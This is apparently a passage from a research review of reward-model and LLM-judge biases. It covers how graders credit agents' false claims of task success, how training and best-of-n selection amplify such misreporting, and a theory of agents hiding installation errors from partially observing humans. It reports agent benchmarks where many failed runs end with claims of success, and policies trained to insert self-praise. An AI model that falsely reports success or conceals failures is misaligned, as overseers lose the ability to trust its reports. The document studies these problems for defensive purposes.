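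All four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study learned from the same dataset, which limits how far the results generalize. In a sample of that data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified this slight preference, as happened with hedges in the older preference datasets. The older Skywork model in the table also learned from this dataset, and formatting turned 46.8% of its correct choices into wrong ones. The figure was about half that for its two successors, which were trained on more and better-filtered data, but formatting still reversed more of their correct choices than any other trait in the table.

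Some forms of polish are harder to name in advance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They tested each reason by adding the trait to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it. From 50 pairs scored by an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspect traits:

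- padding that adds no content
- formal or technical phrasing
- restating the user's own details
- mentioning neighboring topics nobody asked about
- firmer wording than the evidence supports
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

The last trait complicates the finding that reward models penalize hedges. A numerical range can sound expert even when the writer has invented it, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" sounds weak. A broader analysis by He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B favored plain, direct answers with little unnecessary commentary, so it did not consistently reward padding. These explanations are unreliable. Fewer than half of the reasons proposed for this reward model passed the test in both directions, although the researchers filtered the six listed here.

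### Positive words and good news

Reward models seem to score positive words higher when the question calls for them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is.

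Positive words scored higher, as they should, since "love" answers the question better than "murder". In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best", nine models showed this pattern.

When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average, the models were now more sensitive to differences among negative words, although only five of the ten individually showed this reversal. The models mostly rewarded words that suited the question, as reward models should. But Christian and colleagues are concerned that reward models may be less able to tell bad answers apart because developers ask annotators which answer is better and never which is worse.

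None of this is evidence that reward models prefer good news about a model's own work. A positive word is the natural answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?", which has no factual answer. But "yes" and "no" both fit the question "Did the tests pass?", and the reward model may not have the information to tell which is correct.

The emotional-tone column in the table comes from a somewhat more direct test, because the more emotional answer was also the worse one. In Zhou, Huang and colleagues' example, one answer says regretfully that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other calls it "wonderful and exciting" that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The seven reward models made 4.7% to 14.9% fewer correct choices because of tone, and for every model this drop was smaller than the drop from length or formatting. Preference training may even discourage emotional language in some settings. *Why Summaries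 Turn Neutral* (2026) found that training on human feedback suppressed emotional words in summaries in favor of neutral ones.

But a report's tone is separate from whether its news is good. "All twelve tests pass" and "three of the twelve tests fail" are equally unemotional, so a reward model could ignore tone and still prefer the first. A direct test would score both sentences as reports on the same failed work, with and without the log, and hold everything else constant. None of these studies did this. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that grade agents operating a computer, includes a related case. The task required the agent to run git status, a command that lists changed files. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the grader gave the agent's narration more weight than that evidence and marked the run a success. A single case can't show whether the grader favored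 good news or would have accepted the narration whatever it reported.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

If a reward model overvalues length and developers subtract a penalty for each token, the policy will write shorter answers but still gain from anything else the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one trait shifts the policy toward another undesirable trait without improving the true quality of its answers.

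In their length-penalty experiment, where answers became more confident and less accurate on trivia, the reward was

$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}}-\lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score. The researchers ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge costs 0.8 points. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, did not change. A developer who checked only those two results would have called the correction a success. Stated confidence had meanwhile become less informative. On a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, the policy fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

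Ranking accuracy can't reveal this problem, even if the true quality of every answer in the test set is known. It measures how often a reward model picks the better answer from a fixed set of pairs, whereas training rewards new answers that the policy writes. For example, two policies trained with the same corrected reward model could both learn to write shorter answers, one by cutting repetition and the other by cutting hedges. The reward model's ranking accuracy would be the same in both cases, but only the second policy would become overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues' proof is similar. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed, vary only the starting policy, and get outcomes that range from real success to substitution and overcorrection.

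Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score gaps. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but training then pushes the policy harder toward the reward model's preferences, including the mistaken ones. A correction often changes the scale of the scores as a side effect, so it can alter training even when the rankings stay the same.

To catch a substitution, developers have to train a policy on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among a policy's answers, and then check whether true quality improved and whether other traits changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported all of this. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two where the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. One of those two was Fein and colleagues' activation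 correction, though it still improved results on four of five reward models. Another twelve showed that the policy's answers improved but did not track the other traits, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on true quality.

Traits that tend to occur together are the most likely to replace each other. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom other readers had judged at fault in a personal conflict they described. After accounting for the model and the request, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Agreeing takes fewer words than explaining what someone did wrong, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. But the length-penalty experiment found no significant increase in sycophancy, so traits that occur together don't always replace each other.

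Reports of failure may be linked to length in a similar way. The false report "The feature is finished and working" is shorter than an honest account of which three tests fail and what the agent has tried. If the honest account took 25 more tokens, a penalty of λ = 8 would lower its score by 2 points, which could decide a close comparison. An older reward model that scored longer answers higher would have favored the honest account, at least until the policy learned to pad the false one.

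## Do graders credit a claim of success when the work failed?

LLM judges often credit a claim of success when the work failed. But most of the evidence compares different runs, so it can't show how much of the credit comes from the claim itself. Researchers have hardly tested reward models trained on human comparisons, which are the graders the hypothesis was originally about.

### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

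Advani studied two sets of recorded agent runs in which a program checks whether each task succeeded, so the agent's account of its work can't affect the result. The first set contains 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, by agents from eight model families. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change bookings, issue refunds or fix a device. A run succeeds if the system ends in the state the task specifies.

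Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by searching each agent's last message for two sets of phrases. Wording such as "successfully" or "your refund has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and wording such as "I'm unable to" counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
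|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

A human check of 200 runs matched these labels 91.5% of the time. But the phrase search doesn't test each claim separately, so an agent that issued the refund it mentioned but forgot the customer's second request could still count as a false success. False-success rates ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

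In telecom, unlike the other tau2-bench domains, the simulated customer can independently check the state of the system. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when someone can check, or perhaps the customer objects and the agent has to correct itself before the conversation ends. Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis, since tau2-bench has only one such domain and its tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

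The second set comes from AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday app tasks. An agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so Advani didn't need to interpret its wording. Agents reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs, but this figure depends on which runs Advani counted. Advani started with 8,190 runs, then dropped the two of four agent designs that always write "success", along with any run that had no status. This left 1,879 failed runs. Agents reported success in 1,425 of them and failure in 454. The two remaining designs had another 1,042 runs that stopped without reporting a status. Counting all of these as failures would lower the share of false successes to about 49%. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

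The AppWorld counts, unlike those from tau2-bench, also show how often agents misreported successes. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 589 of those reports were true. They wrote "fail" 454 times, all on failed runs. The agents therefore misreported 75.8% of the failures on which they gave a status and apparently none of the successes. The gap is very large, but it could have an innocent cause, such as agents working until their own tests pass.

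A grader can sometimes reasonably rely on claims of success. If every successful tau2-bench run ended with such a claim, 93% of the claims would be true. In the filtered AppWorld runs, only 29% of the claims were true. But even where most claims are true, a grader that relies on them will miss the false ones, and training on its scores would then reward false claims.

### Can LLM judges spot the false claims?

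Advani gave five LLM judges 295 of the customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task and how confident the judge was. From each reply, Advani calculated a failure score f between 0 and 1. The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half:

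$$\text{AUROC}=P(f_{\text{false}}>f_{\text{true}})+\tfrac12\,P(f_{\text{false}}=f_{\text{true}})$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

The best combination of judge and prompt that Advani tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.64. Checklists and turn-by-turn review did not help any judge much, and judges given the full task specification still scored below 0.65. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts contained more information than the judges used.

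Advani attributes the judges' failure to confident wording. Three judges rated how "completed" each run was on a scale from 0 to 1, and they rated runs containing claims of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs containing admissions of failure. Advani reports that this held whatever the outcome. But the two groups were different runs, and the first probably included most of the true successes, which deserved higher scores.

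Comparing only failed runs avoids that problem. An ideal judge would fail them all, but in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs the judges gave the honest failure a higher failure score than the run that claimed success. Some of this is reasonable, because an admission is good evidence of failure and should make a judge surer. The pattern also persisted when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results, so the closing claim can't be the whole cause. Honest failures may look more like failures in the tool record, for example when an agent transfers the customer to a human. Removing only the closing message raised the five judges' average AUROC from 0.53 to 0.56, which could easily be noise with about 100 runs in each group.

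The AppWorld judge results provide even less evidence about whether graders credit claims of success, because the judges saw a list of the agent's app calls without its closing message. They had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this measures how well the judge separated false successes from honest failures. The right answer was "no" for every run in the test, so a perfect judge would have scored 0.5.

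A small rewriting test in Advani's appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of the claim. GPT-4o rewrote the last message of honest failures as a confident report of success, with the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs (24%). The test had no neutral rewrite, so some of those changes could be a response to any new wording. But counting verdicts also misses smaller shifts. If a false claim raises a completion score from 0.2 to 0.4, the verdict is still "failed", but training on the score would favor the claim.

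An experiment on robots included the missing control, a neutral log line. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, Zhao and Yang showed judges clips of a robot losing progress on its task. A log line claiming progress made the judges abandon correct verdicts more often than the neutral line did, by 10 to 35 percentage points. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of web agents, whose verdicts were inflated more by false claims of progress than by a confident tone. That fits the password-reset case, where the false report differs from an honest one mainly in the outcome it reports.

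### Error rates for graders of computer-use agents

*OSReward* measures errors in both directions, which helps distinguish leniency from general inaccuracy. Its 1,019 runs cover websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, and human annotators decided which had succeeded. Each of the 27 LLM judges saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. A harder subset of 284 runs consists mostly of cases the annotators had disagreed on. The table gives error rates, calculated from the published results, for several judges, the average of all 27, and OS-Shepherd, a specially trained grader.

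| Grader | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted, hard subset | Successful runs rejected, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Average of 27 judges | 23.2% | 6.9% | 59.1% | 21.7% |
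| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 40.1% | 1.1% | 85.9% | 2.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 13.4% | 42.4% | 33.7% |

On average, the judges were more than three times as likely to accept a failed run as to reject a successful one. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely to reject a successful run than to accept a failed one, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, was nearly balanced between the two errors. The cheaper judges tended to be the most lenient, which matters because training needs so many verdicts. The researchers estimate that a modest training run would need 51,200, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

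The researchers think the judges are lenient because they follow the agent's account more than the screenshots. Removing the text of both the agent's reasoning and its actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. However, much of that text records what the agent did. Removing only the reasoning changed 11.6% of verdicts, while simply rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6% to 9%. Removing the reasoning also lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, but it should have raised accuracy if the reasoning mainly misled the judges. The reasoning probably helps the judges on most runs and misleads them on some, including the false successes.

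OS-Shepherd shows that training can correct much of the leniency. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on almost 100,000 examples in which strong judges agreed about whether a run had succeeded, then trained it further on false successes. It became much better at catching failures, though it also rejected successful runs more often. The researchers call it a reward model, but it learned from verdicts on outcomes rather than people's preferences between answers, so its results don't show how an ordinary reward model would treat a false report.

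### When an answer praises itself

Grading by rubric, a written list of criteria, raises a related problem, because an answer can include praise for itself. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on an open model from Moonshot AI, includes a rule against any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the user's request. A grader that applied this rule strictly would penalize an agent for adding "This fully meets your requirements" to its report.

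Moonshot says the same rubrics also prohibit self-assessments, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". It warns that the scheme may favor confident and assertive answers even when a question is ambiguous, though it doesn't present this as a measured effect. In an agent's report, "I haven't confirmed that the fix works" could count as a disclaimer, even though it may be the most useful sentence there.

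*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports a case of self-praise after training. Liu and Wang trained copies of a small Qwen model against different rubric-based reward models and tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with checkable instructions such as word limits. Two of the reward models, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, read two answers and compare them. The third, ReVeR, scores each answer separately and can run code to check it.

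| Training | Answers ending in a summary or self-assessment | Of these, claiming compliance | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 72.1% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 75.0% |
| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 63.4% |
| ReVeR, two versions | At most 23 | At most 2 | 76.0% |

With Rubric-ARM, the policy claimed compliance far more often while complying less. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, rose by 9.1 points, or 2.5 after a correction for style. Liu and Wang argue that a judge without tools can check a claim of compliance only by reading the answer, whereas a claim can't change a word count that a program returns. In one of their examples, an answer had to contain the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other and chose correctly every time. Rubric-ARM chose the answer with 13 every time.

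The lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, because Rubric-RM has no tools either, yet the policy trained on it almost never claimed compliance. Liu and Wang's counts don't separate true claims from false ones, but their results are still the closest evidence here about trained reward models, as opposed to prompted judges. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which a model that simulates software environments learned to insert assurances of success. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making its simulations more accurate.

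*Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics, uses a prompt that flags criteria rewarding "I don't know" over a reasonable assumption. The prompt also lists "Does not fabricate data" as a bad criterion, because an answer with no content would pass it. This is a sensible defense against evasive answers, but a rubric without such a criterion may not penalize an invented test result. The prompt does flag criteria that credit a model for declaring a method without carrying it out, which would help against empty claims. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the prompt for reference judgments tells the grader not to reward "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty", which comes closer to addressing the password-reset report.

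### A matched-pair test for reward models

Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may rate a report that discloses partial work lower than one that claims the work is complete. A study could test this directly by having reward models score two reports of the same failed run, one falsely claiming success and one admitting failure, but none appears to have done so.

Yang and colleagues propose a similar evaluation design, which would keep the record of the work fixed and compare an overstated report, a faithful one and one that hedges too much. Because the work is identical, all three should get the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. The hedged report matters because a grader that only penalizes false claims would reward an agent for saying as little as possible.

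A test of reward models should also include successful runs. For each run, let g be the score of a report claiming success minus the score of a report admitting failure, with the execution record in view. The quality of the work cancels out of g because both reports describe the same run. A good grader would have a positive gap on successful runs and a negative one on failed runs. The average gaps can be split into two parts:

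$$b=\frac{g_{\text{success}}+g_{\text{failure}}}{2},\qquad s=\frac{g_{\text{success}}-g_{\text{failure}}}{2}$$

b measures how much the grader favors good news whatever happened, and s measures how much it uses the record. On failed runs the gap is b − s, so the grader scores the false claim higher on average whenever b is larger than s. Suppose a reward model has average gaps of 1.4 on successful runs and 0.6 on failed ones. Then b is 1.0 and s is 0.4. The model uses the record, but under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of 0.6 on failed runs is still a 65% preference for the false claim. If b were 0.4 and s were 1.0, the model would have a 65% preference for the honest report.

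Researchers could score the same pairs without the record, so that the grader has only the report. A preference for the claim would then be harder to interpret, because it could reflect a sensible assumption that most such claims are true. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a comparable test that keeps the robot's task the same but hides the decisive camera view. The grader should then abstain or express more uncertainty. An ordinary reward model returns a single number and can't abstain, but researchers can still check whether its preference for the claim disappears or reverses when they add the record.

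The reports would need to match in length, hedging and detail, since each can affect scores. "All twelve tests pass" and "Nine of the twelve tests pass" are nearly the same length and equally positive in wording, but only the second is true of the password-reset run. A third version, "Three of the twelve tests fail", would show whether a reward model penalizes the bad news or just the word "fail".

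A reward model trained on chat answers might also fail to use a long execution log because its training data contained few of them. Researchers could check for this by pairing reports that differ on a neutral fact, such as which of two files the agent edited. If the reward model doesn't score the correct report higher, its failure to penalize a false success claim may reflect an inability to use the log rather than a bias toward good news. Researchers could start with Advani's rewritten customer-service runs, since each already has an honest ending and a false one for the same record of tool calls.

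## How can a small grading bias make errors point one way?

A small grading bias can make errors point one way because training multiplies the odds of the report the grader scores higher, whether or not that report is true. If a grader scores "done" slightly higher, the policy learns to output "done" more often both after failures, where it is false, and after successes, where it is true. False claims of success therefore become more common and false claims of failure rarer. This can happen even if the policy has no beliefs about the grader.

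### The formula for the trained policy

Preference training usually balances two goals. The policy should earn high scores, but it should also stay close to the model it started from. For a given request x, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

x is the policy's full input, including the log of its work, and y is an answer it might write. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability, and r(x,y) is the grader's score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the policy's drift from the starting model as the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. β sets how strongly drift is penalized, so a large β keeps the policy close to the starting model.

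The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, includes a full derivation, and the idea behind it is simple. Making answer y slightly more likely changes the objective at a rate of r(x,y) − β log(π/π_ref) − β. At the best policy this rate has to be equal for all answers, because otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π gives the formula.

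Real training only approximates this result. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms such as PPO optimize stand-ins for this objective. The formula shows where the reward pushes the policy, but training may stop short of that point or miss it.

### From a score gap to one-sided errors

Suppose the policy can end a run with only two reports, "done" and "not done", and the grader can't see what happened. It pays b more for "done" every time. Dividing the formula for "done" by the formula for "not done" cancels Z(x) and leaves

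$$\frac{\pi(\text{done}|x)}{\pi(\text{not done}|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{done}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{not done}|x)}\;e^{b/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of "done" by e^(b/β). With b = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this factor is e^2, or about 7.4.

A model might start out misreporting 10% of its failures and 10% of its successes. After a failure, its odds of saying "done" are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Training raises them to 0.82, so the model now misreports 45% of its failures. After a success, the odds of "done" start at 9 to 1 and rise to about 66 to 1, so the model wrongly reports failure only 1.5% of the time. The two error rates were equal before training, but the one that favors the model is now 30 times the other.

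| b/β | False success, share of failures | False failure, share of successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 6.3% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 23% | 3.9% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.5% | 30 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.6% | 126 |

These numbers are invented, but a bias of 0.5 is modest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a grader with that bias prefers "done" to "not done" 62% of the time. Training multiplies the policy's odds of saying "done" rather than "not done" by the odds of the grader's preference raised to the power 1/β, which is the first power at β = 1 and the fourth power at β = 0.25. With the larger gap of 0.8 from the password-reset example, where 69 of 100 people picked the false report, the policy would falsely report success in 73% of failures.

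The result also depends on the starting model, because training under this objective can only reweight reports that the model might already write. If the starting model misreported 1% of its failures as successes instead of 10%, the same bias would raise that rate to only 7%. If it never misreported them, the formula would leave the rate at zero.

Small biases can add up over several rounds of training. Some developers periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with the current policy, so that the penalty measures drift from that policy instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. At β = 0.25, a bias of 0.1 would raise false success from 10% to 14% in one round and to 45% after five. The equivalence did not fully hold in the paper's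 experiments, where resetting the starting model and lowering β reached equivalent scores from the reward model, but resetting gave answers of higher true quality.

A biased policy can also look more accurate than the model it replaced. If 90% of runs succeed, the starting model misreports 10% of all runs and the trained policy only 5.8%, because the trained policy misreports fewer of the successes, which make up most runs. It misreports fewer runs overall whenever the success rate is above about 80%. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement, even though the share of "done" reports that are false had risen from 1.2% to 4.8%.

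If the grader makes some use of the record, both kinds of error become rarer, but the imbalance between them stays the same. In the matched-pair test proposed earlier, a grader's score gap between "done" and "not done" was b + s on successful runs and b − s on failed ones, where b measured its preference for good news and s its use of the record. With b = 0.5, raising s from 0 to 0.2 lowers false success from 45% to 27% and false failure from 1.5% to 0.7%. If the starting model's errors are symmetric, the odds of a false success are e^(2b/β), or about 55, times the odds of a false failure, whatever the value of s.

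### How much checking would remove the incentive?

Occasional checks can cancel the advantage of false success claims. If checks catch a fraction q of these claims and the policy loses c points each time, a false claim earns b − qc more than an honest report on average. With b = 0.5 and c = 1, this advantage reaches zero at q = 0.5. In general, the threshold is q = b/c, so larger penalties allow fewer checks. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive a comparable threshold for rewards given for claims no program can verify. Honesty should survive there if an honest attempt earns more reward on average than a bluff.

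| Share of false claims caught | Net payment for a false claim | False success | False failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 0.25 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 75% | −0.25 | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| 100% | −0.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

At the threshold, training no longer makes false success claims more common, but the policy still misreports 10% of its failures, as the starting model did. Its errors still favor it by almost 7 to 1 because "done" still gets extra reward after successes. In this example, errors become symmetric only when checks catch every false claim.

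A heavy penalty also makes false alarms do more harm. With a penalty of c = 5, checks need to catch only 10% of false claims to reach the threshold. But if they also wrongly flag 5% of true claims, "done" earns only 0.25 extra after a success. The policy then wrongly reports failure after 3.9% of its successes, up from 1.5% without false alarms.

Uneven checking works less well than its average catch rate suggests, because the formula applies to each request separately. Suppose that checks catch 90% of false claims on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half, and that something in the request distinguishes the two kinds of task. The average is still 50%, but false success falls to 2% of failures on well-checked tasks and rises to 35% on the others, or about 19% overall. Such a policy would look strategic because it would make false claims mostly where they were unlikely to be caught, but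 it might have learned only that certain kinds of request go with certain kinds of report. A similar association could explain the low rate of false success in Advani's telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the system.

The same thing can happen with wording. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study when preference training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Their mathematics covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. When scores vary among the answers with the trait, training multiplies the trait's odds by

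$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,\big|\,\text{trait}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\,\big|\,\text{no trait}\big]}$$

where both averages are over the starting model's answers. If training is very weak, the direction depends only on which group has the higher average score. If training is strong, the highest-scoring answers dominate.

Suppose the starting model words its false success claims in ten equally common ways. Raters slightly prefer nine of these wordings to the honest report, by 60 to 40. They recognize the tenth as false and prefer the honest report by 99 to 1. The reward model's Bradley-Terry gaps are +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average gap is −0.09, slightly in favor of the honest report. Yet at β = 0.25, training would multiply the odds of a false claim by 4.6, raising the share of failures reported as successes from 10% to 34%. Almost all of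 these false claims would use the nine wordings that raters prefer. False claims would become rarer only if the penalty for drifting from the starting model were extremely heavy, with β above about 10.

A matched-pair test that reports only a reward model's average score gap could miss the problem. Researchers would need to score many versions of the false report and check the highest scores as well as the mean.

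### Choosing the best of several reports

The same bias can appear without any training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a grader picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the model falsely says "done" in 10% of its answers after failing a task, and the grader always scores "done" above "not done". The grader will then pick a false answer whenever there is at least one among the n. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 57% for eight answers.

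| Reports to choose from | False success | False failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 57% | 0.000001% |

A report that wrongly says the task failed is selected only if every report makes the same mistake, since a single correct "done" would beat it. These errors therefore almost disappear. The model still writes each report as accurately as before, so selection alone makes the remaining errors lean toward claiming success.

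The 57% is an upper limit, because real scores also depend on other features of a report. If scores for both kinds of report had a standard deviation of 1, and "done" reports scored only 0.5 higher on average, picking the best of eight would produce a false claim of success in about 18% of failed runs and a false claim of failure in about 5% of successful ones. The calculation also assumes that all eight reports describe the same failed run. With eight separate attempts at the task, some might succeed, and the report picked could then be a true claim of success.

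Common measures of progress wouldn't reveal the problem. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that, if no two answers tie, the highest-scoring of n answers outscores a fresh answer from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), or 89% for eight samples. The drift from the original model, measured by KL, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight samples. A developer would see a large gain in score with limited drift.

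Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap in average score between two kinds of reply predicts which kind gets selected more often. They took many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer and, for each one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Next, they had a reward model pick the best of N ordinary replies. As N grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. This supports the idea that selection amplifies a scoring bias in the direction of the bias, although agreeing with a user's mistake is a different behavior from claiming to have finished a task.

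### When the grader sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues reach a related result in a model where the AI never reports on its own work. A person compares runs after seeing only part of what happened, and the AI can influence what that person sees. As before, G is the true value of a run and G_obs is the value the person expects from what they observed. Averaged over a policy's runs, these become J and J_obs. If E⁺ is the average overestimation error and E⁻ the average underestimation error, then

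$$E^{+}-E^{-}=J_{\text{obs}}-J$$

because every run's overestimate minus its underestimate equals the gap between its apparent and true value. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the person overestimates the policy's runs by more on average, and the policy appears better.
- Overjustification: the person underestimates the policy's runs by less on average, but the policy is truly worse.

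Overjustification means giving up something useful in order to look good. In the paper's example, a PhD student spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work in detail. The advisor ends up better informed, but they have no time to plan what comes next.

The main result, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy that is truly best with one that looks best to the person. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so the difference J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, it must have a higher overestimation error, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which meets the definition of overjustification.

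The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The state of the computer must fully determine what the person observes. The person must choose between runs by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the value they expect each run to have. The AI's developers must have unlimited comparisons, and training must find the policy with the highest apparent value, with no penalty for drift. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the policy to represent anything as false or to intend anything.

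Adding numbers to the software-installation example described earlier shows how the incentive works. After installing graphics drivers, an agent can stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. If it tries, it can log any error or hide it. Stopping is worth 1 in total, a successful installation 11, and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − h, where h is how much the person dislikes concealment. When the log mentions only the drivers, the person's suspicion is the probability they give to a hidden failure rather than to the agent having stopped.

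If h = 1, the installation has a 50% chance of succeeding, and suspicion is 50%, then a run with such a log is equally likely to be worth 1 or −5. The person therefore values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 they give to a visible failure.

| Policy | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
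| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the person's choices selects the policy that hides errors, even though logging them is truly better. Training favors hiding as long as suspicion is below 5/(5 + h), where h measures how much people dislike concealment. That threshold is 83% in this case and would fall to 50% if h rose to 5. Lang and colleagues trained small reward models on simulated choices, and the best policy switched from hiding to logging at exactly the predicted threshold.

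More suspicion isn't always better. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success and suspicion is 90%. The agent should stop after installing the drivers. Stopping there is worth 1, but the person would value the resulting log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the person would value that log at −2.5 too. Training therefore selects for overjustification, in which the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to avoid looking as if it hid something.

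A person who sees only part of what happens doesn't always overrate the AI. Training rewards actions that look good to the person, and misleading them is only one way to look good. Lang and colleagues construct a case where training selects an action that is better than it looks. The best action looks the same as a terrible one, so the agent settles for a mediocre action whose true value the person underestimates.

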